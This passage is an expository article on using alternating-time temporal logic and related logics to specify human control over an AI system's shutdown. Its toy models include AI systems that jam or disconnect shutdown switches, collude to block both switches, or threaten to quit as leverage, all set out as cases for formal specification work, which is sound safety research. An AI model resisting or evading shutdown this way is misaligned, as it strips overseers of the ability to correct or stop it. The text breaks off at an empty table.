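# Collective human control as a group's strategic ability in alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic

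## What does it mean to say that a group has a strategy to ensure an outcome?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what groups of agents can bring about over time in a system that other agents also influence. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a state, a company or an AI system. A coalition is any set of agents, even if they have never met or agreed on anything. The central formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, is true when the coalition C has a joint strategy that ensures φ no matter what the agents outside C do. Computer scientists devised ATL in the 1990s to specify hardware and software that has to work in an environment it doesn't control. If C consists of people or governments and an AI system is outside it, the formula is one possible way to state the claim that people control the system.

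Some AI safety researchers want specifications precise enough for a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and ideally collective deliberation would settle its risk criteria. A verifier provides an auditable guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Existing specifications of this kind cover problems like collision avoidance in robotics. "People keep control of this system" is an obvious further candidate, but a verifier can't check it until someone writes it in a language whose formulas are true or false of a world model.

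### Runs and powers

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention a probabilistic version of it as one option. Temporal logic describes runs, which are infinite sequences of states that the system could pass through. It has three main operators. Xφ means that φ holds in the next state, Fφ means that φ holds now or in some later state, and Gφ means that φ holds now and in every later state. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds the quantifiers ∀, "on every run", and ∃, "on some run".

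LTL and CTL cannot express who brought an event about. Suppose an AI system is either running or halted, and can't restart once halted. In one version, its operators decide each round whether to halt it. In another, the AI decides, and nothing the operators do has any effect. Both versions have the same runs, in which the system either goes on for ever or halts for good after some number of rounds. Every formula of LTL or CTL therefore has the same truth value in both, so neither logic can distinguish a system that people can stop from one that only the system itself can stop. For example, "It halts sooner or later", F halted, is false of both, because one of the runs never halts. "As long as it runs, it could halt next", ∀G(running → ∃X halted), is true of both.

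*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, the 2002 article by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman that gives ATL its standard form, illustrates the point with a smaller example. A process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y. In one model, the environment chooses y independently of the process's choice of x in the same step. In another, it can base y on the new value of x. The two models have the same runs, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal forever.

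Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol for sharing memory between processors. Engineers had checked it against the CTL requirement ∀G(∃F read ∧ ∃F write), meaning that at every point, some run leads to a state where a given processor reads, and some run leads to a state where it writes. This holds whenever all the processors could cooperate to give it access. The ATL requirement ∀G(⟨⟨proc⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨proc⟩⟩F write) is stronger because it guarantees that the processor can get access whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues call the weaker property "collaborative possibility" and the stronger one "adversarial possibility". An AI system that people can halt only with its cooperation has the weaker property, which few people would call control.

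In a claim about what people are able to do, the people must choose their actions for a purpose while the AI's behaviour varies freely. The usual way of including people in a world model instead lets their behaviour vary. Because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable seems infeasible, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model specify a class of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against every combination. This suits a guarantee such as "the system injures nobody, whatever people do", but not a claim about people's abilities.

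### Structures, strategies and the truth condition

ATL gets this from its models. A concurrent game structure has the following parts:

- a finite set N of agents;
- a finite set Q of states, with a list of the propositions that are true in each;
- for every agent and every state, at least one available move;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every combination of moves.

All agents move at once, and their combined moves determine the next state without any randomness. Games in which the players take turns are a special case where at most one agent has more than one move in each state.

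A strategy for an agent is a function from histories to moves. It takes any finite sequence of states that might have occurred so far and returns a move available in the last of them. A joint strategy F_C for a coalition C contains one strategy for each member. Now fix a state q and a joint strategy F_C, and collect every run from q in which the members of C follow F_C while the agents outside C make any moves open to them. Alur and colleagues call this set of runs the outcomes of F_C and write it out(q, F_C). The truth condition is then short:

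The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at a state q if and only if the group C has a joint strategy F_C such that φ holds on every run in out(q, F_C), the set of runs that can occur from q when the members of C follow F_C.

For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, this means that φ holds in the state after q on all those runs. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ, it means that each of those runs reaches a state where φ holds, and for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ, that φ holds in every state of every such run.

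The same condition can be stated as a game between two players. In each round, a protagonist chooses moves for all the members of C, and then an antagonist, who sees those moves, chooses for everyone else. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true when the protagonist has a winning strategy. The game therefore treats the agents outside C as a single opponent who does the worst the model permits, even if in reality they are indifferent or at odds with one another. This is useful for claims about AI because the truth condition does not depend on the AI's goals. A true formula stays true whatever those goals are, provided that the model includes everything the AI can do. The drawback is that a formula may be false because of behaviour that no agent would ever engage in.

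Strategies may depend on the whole history, but for ATL formulas this makes no difference, because if a coalition has a strategy that works, it also has one that depends only on the current state. Jamroga (2015) points out in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* that a concurrent game structure cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about the current state, so the basic logic describes agents who always know it.

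### The grammar of ATL and the origins of the two logics

The formulas of ATL follow a short grammar, in which p is any atomic proposition and C any coalition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U φ)

The operator U is "until": φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and that φ holds at every point before it. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ abbreviates ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(true U φ). Every temporal operator has a coalition directly in front of it, and formulas can nest. Alur and colleagues illustrate the nesting with a train and the controller of a railway gate:

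⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out_of_gate ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out_of_gate)

Whenever the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the controller can keep it outside forever. The ATL formula for this claim begins with the empty coalition ∅, which has no moves to choose and so "ensures" only what happens on every run. The coalition N of all agents can choose any single run. CTL's two quantifiers are therefore the limiting cases of ATL's, where ∀ is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ and ∃ is ⟨⟨N⟩⟩. So if "everyone together" includes the AI system, saying that this group can ensure an outcome means only that the outcome is possible.

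Long-run ability builds up from ability over a single round. The formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ

is true in every state of every model: a coalition can reach φ eventually just in case φ holds already, or the coalition can force the next state to be one from which it can reach φ eventually. A larger language, ATL*, drops the rule that ties each temporal operator to a coalition, and so allows one strategy to serve a compound goal such as Fφ ∧ Fψ. There memory does matter. Jamroga gives the case of a robot that has to clean and also to deliver. A rule that always returns the same action in the same state can never get it to do both. (Strategy logic goes further and gives the strategies themselves names.)

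The one-round part of ATL has a separate origin in coalition logic, which Pauly introduced in *Logic for Social Software* (2001). The coalition logic formula [C]φ means that C can bring about φ in the next state. In ATL notation this is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, and coalition logic is the fragment of ATL whose only temporal operator is X. Pauly was working on what Rohit Parikh had named social software, the study of procedures such as voting and cake-cutting with the methods computer scientists use on programs. On this view, proving that a voting procedure has no dictator is something like proving that a program has no bug. Pauly took his semantics largely from social choice theory.

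Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented ATL at a conference in 1997 as a language for open systems, meaning machines whose behaviour depends on their environment as well as on their own state. Researchers had already posed game-like questions about such systems, such as whether a controller that chooses only some of a machine's transitions can keep the machine within a set of safe states. For each problem, they had kept the standard formulas and interpreted them in a new way, whereas ATL expresses the game in the formulas themselves. Jamroga describes the two logics as independent inventions, and traces the wish for a logic of ability in artificial intelligence back at least to a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes.

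### Two governments and two switches

A small model illustrates the definitions. It applies the standard semantics and has no published source. Two governments, g1 and g2, share control of the switches that halt an AI system, a. In every round, each government presses switch 1, presses switch 2 or waits. If both press the same switch in the same round, the system halts permanently. Otherwise, it keeps running. The AI also has moves, such as "comply" and "resist", but they have no effect.

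The structure has three agents and two states, running and halted. In each state there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of moves. From the halted state all 18 lead back to halted. From the running state the governments' moves settle the next state as follows, whichever move the AI makes:

| | g2 presses 1 | g2 presses 2 | g2 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 presses 1 | halted | running | running |
| g1 presses 2 | running | halted | running |
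| g1 waits | running | running | running |

In the running state, the formula ⟨⟨g1,g2⟩⟩X halted is true if some pair of moves for the governments leads to halted whichever of its two moves the AI makes. "Both press 1" and "both press 2" are such pairs, though one would be enough.

For ⟨⟨g1⟩⟩X halted to be true, g1 would need a single move that leads to halted whatever g2 and a do. But if g2 waits, the system keeps running whichever of its three moves g1 makes, so the formula is false. ⟨⟨g2⟩⟩X halted is also false, because the table is symmetric between g1 and g2. ⟨⟨g1⟩⟩F halted allows g1 more time, but it is false too, because g2 can keep waiting forever. ⟨⟨g1,a⟩⟩F halted is false for the same reason, so the AI's cooperation does not help g1.

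Each government alone can keep the system running by waiting in every round, so ⟨⟨g1⟩⟩G ¬halted is true. Halting the system takes both governments. Jamroga's running example is similar. Two equally strong robots push a carriage in opposite directions around a track with three positions. Neither robot alone can hold the carriage in place, because the other may push while it waits or wait while it pushes, but together they can. A single robot can still keep the carriage away from one chosen position forever, if the carriage does not start there.

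The closest published example to the two switches is a version of the coordinated-attack problem in Pauly's dissertation. Two generals choose independently between morning and evening, and they win if and only if they attack at the same time. Pauly used the game to show a limit of the models ATL then used. In those models, each of an agent's choices was a set of states, and any combination of one choice per agent had to have exactly one state in common. But each general's choice leaves both winning and losing possible, so the two choices have both states in common. The game could fit such a model only if victory was split into a morning victory and an evening victory, and defeat likewise. The concurrent game structures of 2002 do not need this split, because δ can map any combination of moves to any state.

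### The laws of collective power

Pauly describes one-round power by an effectivity function, a device from social choice theory. For each coalition C it gives the sets of states into which C can force the next state. C is effective for a set when some joint move of C makes the next state fall within that set, whatever the others do. In the running state of the two-switch model the effectivity function is this:

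| Coalition | Sets into which it can force the next state |
|---|---|
| nobody, or a alone | {running, halted} |
| g1 or g2, with or without a | {running}; {running, halted} |
| g1 and g2, with or without a | {running}; {halted}; {running, halted} |

The lists never shrink as the coalition grows, and this is a general law. If every member of C belongs to D, then

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ → ⟨⟨D⟩⟩Xφ.

If a coalition C has a strategy to ensure an outcome, so does any larger coalition that contains C, because the members of C can follow the same strategy whatever the newcomers do.

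Pauly offers a counterexample to the law. A team of football-playing robots might lose its ability to win when a broken robot joins it and blocks the goal at which the team is shooting. This cannot happen in a concurrent game structure. The broken robot was in the model before it joined, and C's winning strategy already worked whatever the outsiders did, including that robot. When the robot joins, the only change is that the joint strategy now sets its moves. Likewise, adding a saboteur to a coalition of humans does not weaken the coalition in the model, because the joint strategy chooses every member's moves.

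Disjoint coalitions can combine their powers. If C and D have no member in common, then

(⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ⟨⟨D⟩⟩Xψ) → ⟨⟨C ∪ D⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ).

If two groups C and D have no members in common, and C can ensure φ while D can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both. C's move secures φ whatever D does, and D's move secures ψ whatever C does, so each group can simply play its own move. Pauly calls this superadditivity. It implies that a larger group can ensure anything a smaller group within it can, because the added members can be treated as ensuring something trivially true. The law needs more care over longer stretches of time. If C can keep φ true forever and D can keep ψ true forever, together they can keep both true forever. But if C can make φ true at some time and D can make ψ true at some time, together they can achieve each but may not be able to make both true at the same time.

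Two opposed coalitions can never both ensure contrary outcomes. For C and D with no common member,

¬(⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ⟨⟨D⟩⟩X¬φ).

If a group can ensure φ, a group with no members in common with it cannot ensure ¬φ. Otherwise the two groups together could ensure φ ∧ ¬φ, which no state satisfies. So if the two governments can halt the system in the next round, the AI has no strategy that keeps it running through that round. Groups that share a member can have strategies for contradictory outcomes. In the two-switch model, g1 and g2 can ensure a halt by both pressing, and g1 alone can prevent one by waiting. Both can be true because g1 cannot press and wait in the same round.

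This law holds for power but not for entitlement. Pauly imagines Alice and Bob entering a room with one empty chair. Alice may have the right to sit on it, and Bob may have the right to sit on it or leave it empty, though they cannot both exercise those rights as they like. Two authorities can likewise hold contrary legal powers over one AI system, but they cannot both have strategies to ensure contrary outcomes.

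Pauly also proved that an effectivity function is exactly that of some one-round game if it meets four conditions: no coalition can ensure the impossible, every coalition can ensure what is trivially true, all agents together can ensure anything not already excluded, and disjoint coalitions can combine their powers. Jamroga's later version of the theorem adds a condition that matters only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Any other fact about what coalitions can ensure in a single round depends on the particular model.

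In ATL, the fact that an AI cannot ensure that it keeps running does not imply that people can ensure that it halts. Suppose a government presses one of two switches while the AI simultaneously chooses which one is live, and the AI halts if the government presses the live switch. Neither side can ensure its outcome in the next round, because the other side always has a choice that would defeat it. Alur and colleagues give an abstract game of this form, and they note that the inference does hold when agents take turns, since one side or the other then always has a winning strategy. When moves are simultaneous, anyone who claims that people can halt the system has to give a strategy for the people, and showing that the AI has no strategy to stop them is not enough. A government that pressed a switch at random each round would almost certainly hit the live one before long if the AI could not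 foresee its choices, but this does not count as ensuring a halt in ATL, where a strategy returns a definite move and has to succeed on every run.

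## Which formula says that people are in control?

Someone who says that people control whether an AI system halts may mean that they can halt it, that they can either halt it or keep it running, or that the system cannot stop them from halting it. Let H be the coalition of all human agents in the model (who belongs in it is a separate problem), let a be the AI system, and suppose for now that there are no other agents. For a single round, the three claims are:

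- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted: people can bring about a halt.
- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X ¬halted: people can bring about a halt, and they can also bring about the opposite.
- ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬halted: the AI cannot prevent a halt.

In the two-switch example all three are true. In other models they come apart.

### One-sided and two-sided power

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted rules out any move by which the AI could defeat the people's joint strategy, but it does not require the outcome to depend on people. Suppose a timer switches the system off at the end of the round whatever anyone does. Every joint strategy of H then ensures a halt, so the formula is true even though people do not control the outcome. The formulas ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X halted and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X halted are true for the same reason.

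The second candidate excludes the timer, because people have no strategy that keeps the system running. It asks for two strategies, one for each outcome, and leaves people to choose between them. Alur and colleagues use the same pattern over a longer stretch of time in their railway example:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out_of_gate → ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F(request ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬grant))

Whenever the train is outside the gate, it can reach a point where it has asked to enter and the controller can either eventually grant the request or withhold permission forever. The gloss on this formula is that the controller decides whether the train may enter.

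Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, builds a classification out of the two conjuncts. For any coalition C and any claim φ about the next state, C either can or cannot ensure φ, and either can or cannot ensure ¬φ. Exactly one of four cases therefore holds. Each case also limits what the agents outside C can do:

| Status of C | C can ensure φ | C can ensure ¬φ | Possible status of the agents outside C |
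|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | full inability |
| Positive determination | yes | no | positive determination or full inability |
| Adverse determination | no | yes | adverse determination or full inability |
| Full inability | no | no | any of the four |

In the two-switch example, the governments together have full control over whether the system halts in the next round, and the AI has full inability. Each government alone has adverse determination, since it can keep the system running but cannot halt it. Wang's own example of adverse determination is a member of a board that acts only by unanimous consent. Wang's example of positive determination is a monitor who, like each of several colleagues, can trigger an emergency shutdown. The monitor can guarantee the shutdown but cannot prevent it, because a colleague may trigger it.

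The first row of the table follows from the law that disjoint coalitions never both have strategies for contrary outcomes. Suppose H can ensure φ and can also ensure ¬φ. Then the AI can ensure neither, because in each case H has a strategy for the opposite outcome. So if people have full control over an issue, the AI has full inability over it.

The converse can fail when agents move simultaneously, because both sides may have full inability. This happens in the earlier game where the AI chooses which switch is live. Wang's counterexample is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails at the same time and neither can guarantee that the coins match or that they differ.

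Wang suggests full inability as a specification for containing an AI system. The usual requirement is that the system be unable to force a harmful event, such as a breach of its sandbox. Wang argues that this is too weak, because a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs could use that power as leverage. A system with full inability can neither force a breach nor guarantee that none occurs. Wang adds that full inability does not ensure a good outcome, and that designers should combine it with positive abilities for trusted supervisors. This is because people may have full inability too, as the last row of the table shows.

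Two-sided control is a demanding standard for shutdown. Suppose the AI in the two-switch example had an extra move, "quit", that halts it whatever the governments do. The governments could still halt it but could no longer ensure that it keeps running, so their status would drop from full control to positive determination. This hardly matters if they only want an emergency stop, but it matters a good deal if the system runs a power grid and can threaten to quit. Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation of the shutdown problem, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is two-sided in a similar way, since it requires that an agent try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its shutdown button.

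### What "cannot prevent" leaves open

The third candidate, that the AI cannot prevent a halt, can be written ⟦a⟧X halted in the notation of Alur and colleagues. They write ⟦A⟧ψ when the agents in A have no joint strategy that makes ψ false, so that A cannot "avoid" ψ, whereas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that A can "enforce" ψ. The third candidate is weaker than ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted, but the two are easy to confuse. Alur and colleagues themselves describe ⟦a⟧Gφ in their introduction as the ability of everyone except a to ensure Gφ, but their later definitions support that reading only for special classes of games, such as those in which agents take turns.

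A related requirement appears in work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that an agent not stop humans from pressing the shutdown button. This restricts what the agent does, while aX halted concerns what it could do. An AI that could always prevent a halt, but never would, meets the requirement and still makes the formula false. The formula becomes true only if the modeller leaves the preventive moves out of the model, which needs its own justification. An AI could also let people press the button but disconnect its wires, so that pressing it does not halt the AI. The paper deals with this case by separately requiring the agent to shut down when someone presses the button.

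With more than one AI system, the third candidate is even weaker if it covers each system only separately. Suppose one AI can block switch 1, another can block switch 2, and the governments press a switch at the same moment. Neither AI can prevent a halt alone, because the governments may press the switch it cannot block, but together the two AIs can block both switches. Wang's measure of robustness is meant for this kind of collusion. A system is k-robust with respect to φ if every coalition of at most k agents has full inability over φ. Wang includes human coalitions, but a claim about human control would make more sense if it counted only coalitions of AI systems, since people are supposed to have power over φ.

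### An AI that jams one switch

A variant of the two-switch example shows how far apart "people can ensure a halt" and "the AI cannot prevent a halt" may be. In every round, the AI now blocks one of the two switches at the same moment as the governments press. The system halts if both governments press the same switch and the AI has blocked the other one. The next state is as follows:

| | AI blocks 1 | AI blocks 2 |
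|---|---|---|
| Both governments press 1 | running | halted |
| Both governments press 2 | halted | running |
| Anything else | running | running |

The governments agree in advance on which switch to press in each round. Even so, as in the game with one live switch, neither side can ensure its outcome in the next round, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬halted are both false. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is also false, because the governments can't ensure a halt even with unlimited rounds. As long as the system runs, the history is just a string of running states, so any joint strategy fixes which switch the governments press in each round. The AI has a sequence of moves that blocks exactly those switches, and if it plays that sequence, the system never halts.

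The AI cannot guarantee that it keeps running through even one round, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬halted is also false. The governments can still keep the system running by waiting. In Wang's terms, they have adverse determination over a halt in the next round, and the AI has full inability.

If the governments share a coin that the AI cannot see, they can toss it in every round and both press switch 1 on heads and switch 2 on tails. Whatever the AI chooses, it blocks the switch they press with probability 1/2, so they halt it within T rounds with probability 1 − 2^(−T), which is 1023/1024 for T = 10. On average, they need two rounds. They cannot do better against an AI that also chooses at random, because no way of pressing the switches then succeeds more than half the time.

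*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) analyses a game with the same structure. One player throws snowballs at the left or right window while the other stands behind one of them. For every deterministic strategy of the thrower, the other player has a strategy of always standing behind the window that the thrower doesn't choose. The thrower therefore cannot guarantee a hit, a conclusion the paper calls "rather counterintuitive". If the thrower chooses by tossing a coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2, so the thrower eventually hits with probability 1. A deterministic strategy is vulnerable because the history determines its next move and the opponent can see the history. The opponent can't predict a randomised strategy's move in this way, because the choice is made only at the moment of play.

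The ATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted can understate control, because it is false in the jamming variant, just as it would be if the switches had never worked. The weaker formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬halted distinguishes the two cases, but it can overstate control. Suppose there are 1,000 switches, the AI blocks all but one, and the governments get a single attempt. The AI still has no strategy that guarantees they fail, because they might press the working switch. But if the AI chooses at random which switch to leave working, their chance of pressing it is one in a thousand.

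The probability of 1023/1024 depends on the coin being both secret and shared. If the AI sees the result before it blocks a switch, the probability falls to zero. If each government tosses its own coin, they both press any given switch with probability 1/4, so they succeed in a round with probability 1/4 whichever switch the AI blocks. No other pair of independent choices guarantees a higher chance. The probability that they have halted the system after ten such rounds is about 94%, and they need 25 rounds to match the probability that ten rounds with a shared coin give them.

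Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) study this loss in general in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*. They compare the best result a team can guarantee against an adversary in two cases, when its members can correlate their random choices and when they randomise separately. With n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, the first guarantee can be as much as m^(n−2) times the second, and they prove that it is never more. For two governments, one AI and two switches, the bound is 2. The jamming variant reaches this bound, since its two guarantees are 1/2 and 1/4.

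### Guarantees with a probability

A logic with probabilities can state what the governments do achieve. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extend a probabilistic version of ATL called rPATL to games with simultaneous moves. Its formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] is true when C can ensure that ψ has a probability of at least q whatever the other agents do. Goals can carry a deadline, so that F≤10 means "within ten steps". In the jamming variant, with a shared secret coin,

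⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥q[F≤10 halted]

is true for every q up to 1023/1024 and false above it.

Using probabilities also removes the difference between what people can ensure and what the AI cannot prevent. In the finite games that Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider, the highest probability of success that one side can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other side can limit it. In a single round of jamming, the governments can guarantee a probability of at least 1/2, and the AI can ensure that they get no more. The two ATL formulas give opposite impressions of this game because each concerns whether one side can win with certainty, and neither side can.

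The probability of halting depends on how the logic treats a coalition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues split the players into two opposing coalitions and analyse a two-player game, which in effect gives the governments a shared coin. The probabilistic ATL in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead builds a coalition's strategy from a separate strategy for each member, so the members have a shared coin only if the modeller adds one. Anyone who quotes a probability of halting should say which assumption it rests on.

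De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three grades of success. A player wins surely if every run reaches the target, almost surely if the probability of reaching it is 1, and limit-surely if the player can make that probability arbitrarily close to 1, though not necessarily equal to 1. The ATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted requires a sure win, while jamming allows an almost-sure win.

Another of their snowball games, adapted to shutdown, illustrates the third grade. Suppose the AI has a countermeasure that works only once. If the AI fires it just as the governments press the switch, it destroys the switch. If the AI fires it at any other time, it is wasted, and the governments can then halt the system whenever they like. If the governments press with a small probability p in each round, the AI's chance of firing at the right moment is at most p, so they succeed with probability at least 1 − p. To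 reach 99.9% they set p to 1/1000, but if the AI does not fire, they wait an average of 1,000 rounds before they press. De Alfaro and colleagues show that in games of this grade there is no bound even on the expected time to reach the goal. If a late halt is as bad as none, the specification needs a deadline as well as a probability.

The probabilities in the model may be uncertain. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces each exact probability with an interval and calculates the guarantee for the worst values within it. If an unblocked switch in the jamming variant works between 90% and 99% of the time, the worst-case success rate is 45% per round, and the guarantee over ten rounds falls from 99.9% to about 99.7%.

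### Control that lasts

All of this concerns people's power from one starting point, but control over an AI system should also survive its use. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed requirements for a corrigible system, including that it preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates the list but sets this requirement aside to concentrate on whether a system tolerates being shut down. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, counts persistence among five core properties of a controllable system, meaning that control has to remain effective through long interactions, tool use and later adaptation.

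ATL offers at least four ways to state a lasting power. The applications to shutdown are new here, but the second formula is what Alur and colleagues call controllability, and the third has the same form as their requirement that a processor can always get access to memory.

1. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted: people can halt the system sooner or later.
2. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe: people can keep things safe forever.
3. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted: on every run, whatever anyone does, people can still halt the system.
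4. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted): people can keep the system running forever and be able to halt it at every point.

In formula 4, the outer strategy keeps the system running and the inner one halts it. The two strategies do not conflict, because in ATL an inner ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ lets the coalition choose a new strategy.

Five small models separate the formulas. The first is the original two-switch example, in which the AI's moves have no effect, and the next three modify it. In the second, the governments can jointly disconnect the switches, after which the system runs forever. In the third, the AI can disconnect them at the end of any round in which the governments have not halted it. In the fourth, the AI can do serious harm once, and the harm takes effect even if the governments press a switch in the same round, but the switches work from then on. In the fifth, a harmless system runs forever and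 has no switch. The proposition "safe" is false after a disconnection and in the state where the AI has just done harm, and true everywhere else. At the start, the formulas have these values:

| Model | 1. Can halt | 2. Can keep safe | 3. Nobody can lose the ability | 4. Can use and keep the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | true | true | true | true |
| Governments can disconnect | true | true | false | true |
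| AI can disconnect | true | true | false | false |
| AI can do harm once | true | false | true | true |
| Harmless, no switch | false | true | false | false |

Formula 1 is true in the third model because the governments can press immediately. If they let the system run for even one round, they may never be able to halt it again, so they can be sure of turning it off only if they give up any use of it. Formula 1 also includes no deadline. De Alfaro and colleagues show that a player with a strategy that is certain to reach a target in a finite game can reach it within as many rounds as the game has states, but a realistic model may have very many states.

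Formula 2 is about safety, which neither implies control nor follows from it. In the fifth model, every run is safe, so every coalition, including the AI alone, can "ensure" safety, even though people have no influence over anything. In the fourth, people can always halt the system, but they cannot prevent the harm because it comes too soon. A specification for a dangerous system would need formula 2 alongside one of the others.

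Formulas 3 and 4 differ in how they treat people's own mistakes. The outer coalition in formula 3 is empty, so the formula covers every run, including those on which people act foolishly. If the governments can disconnect the switches, even deliberately and by agreement, formula 3 is false. This requirement is reasonable if the aim is to protect later generations from the decisions of earlier ones. But it also rules out any system to which people could irrevocably hand over power, and some would regard the freedom to do that as part of control. Formula 4 requires only that people have some way of using the system that guarantees they never lose the switch.

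The word "running" in formula 4 is essential. Without it, the formula is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted, which is equivalent to formula 1 if halting is permanent. The shortened formula implies formula 1 because G covers the present state, so if people can always keep the ability to halt the system, they have it now. For the converse, suppose that people can halt the system from the present state and that they follow a strategy that does so. Until the system halts, they can still halt it by continuing the strategy. Once it has halted, "halted" is true in that state and every later one, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true as well. People therefore keep the ability forever, but only because they used it. In the third model, where the AI can disconnect the switches, the shortened formula is true for this reason, and formula 4 is false. If the AI could restart itself after a halt, the argument for the converse would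 fail, because the restarted system might have no working switch.

Formula 4 also excludes some harmless systems. If an AI can quit, or if a power cut can stop it, people cannot ensure that it keeps running, and the formula is false even though they can always turn it off. One remedy is to replace "running" with a proposition such as "unpressed", which is true until the governments have pressed a switch together:

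⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(unpressed ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted)

This formula means that people can leave the switches alone forever without losing the ability to halt the system. It is false if the AI can disconnect the switches, but an AI that quits does not make it false, because the system has then halted without anyone pressing a switch.

Neither version is true of the jamming variant, because the inner formula still demands certainty. The grammar of rPATL allows nesting, so the lasting claim can be made probabilistic. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' grammar has no G, but the claim that people can ensure Gψ with probability 1 is the same as the claim that they can hold the probability of F¬ψ to 0:

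⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≤0[F ¬(running ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.999[F≤10 halted])]

People can keep the system running while always being able to halt it within ten rounds with probability at least 99.9%. This is true of the jamming variant if the governments have the shared secret coin. They wait for as long as they want the system to run, and start tossing the coin when they want it to stop.

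## Who is the coalition when humanity, a government or an institution is meant?

The ATL formula for "humanity can halt this system", ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted, is the weakest claim of its kind because a coalition has all the powers of any smaller coalition within it. The formula is therefore true if any group of people can ensure a halt, even if that group is a single ruler with a private switch. It is also true if a halt needs the consent of everyone alive, in which case one refusal prevents it.

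An example with five governments, g1 to g5, shows how much the formula leaves open. In every round, each government votes for or against halting an AI system. They vote simultaneously, and the AI's moves have no effect. Like the two-switch example, this one applies the standard semantics and has no published source. The governments might use any of these rules:

- Majority: the system halts if at least three governments vote to halt it.
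- One ruler: it halts if g1 votes to halt it.
- Two vetoes: it halts if g1, g2 and at least one other government vote to halt it.
- Unanimity: it halts if all five vote to halt it.

Five governments can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one and leaving out the AI. A coalition that can halt the system is minimal if removing any one member would leave it unable to do so.

| Rule | Coalitions that can halt it | Minimal ones | Coalitions that can keep it running |
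|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| One ruler | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Two vetoes | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 31 |

With two vetoes, a coalition needs g1, g2 and at least one of the other three governments, so seven coalitions have the power to halt. Majority rule and one ruler both give 16 coalitions that power, but they divide it differently. The minimal coalitions show the difference, since under one ruler the other four governments add no power to any coalition they join.

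A coalition can keep the system running exactly when the governments outside it cannot halt it, so the two counts in each row add up to 32. Vetoes make it much easier to keep the system running than to stop it. Either veto holder can keep it running alone, and so can the other three governments together. If the same rule applied to a vote on letting the system continue, 25 coalitions could halt it and only 7 could keep it running. The reliability of an emergency stop therefore depends on what happens when a vote fails, as well as on who has a vote.

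Both ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X ¬halted are true under all four rules. The governments together always have what Wang calls full control, so even the two-sided formula does not distinguish a dictatorship from a democracy.

### Which members are enough?

To separate the rules, a formula has to mention smaller coalitions. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Quantified Coalition Logic*, replace the list of members in coalition logic with a description P. The formula ⟨P⟩φ means that some coalition fitting P can ensure φ in the next state, and [P]φ means that every coalition fitting P can. (Pauly's square brackets enclose a particular coalition and mean simply that it can.) A description may specify who is in the coalition, who is not, and how many members it has. If the descriptions cover only coalitions of governments, the example gives these results:

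| Claim | Formula | Majority | One ruler | Two vetoes | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
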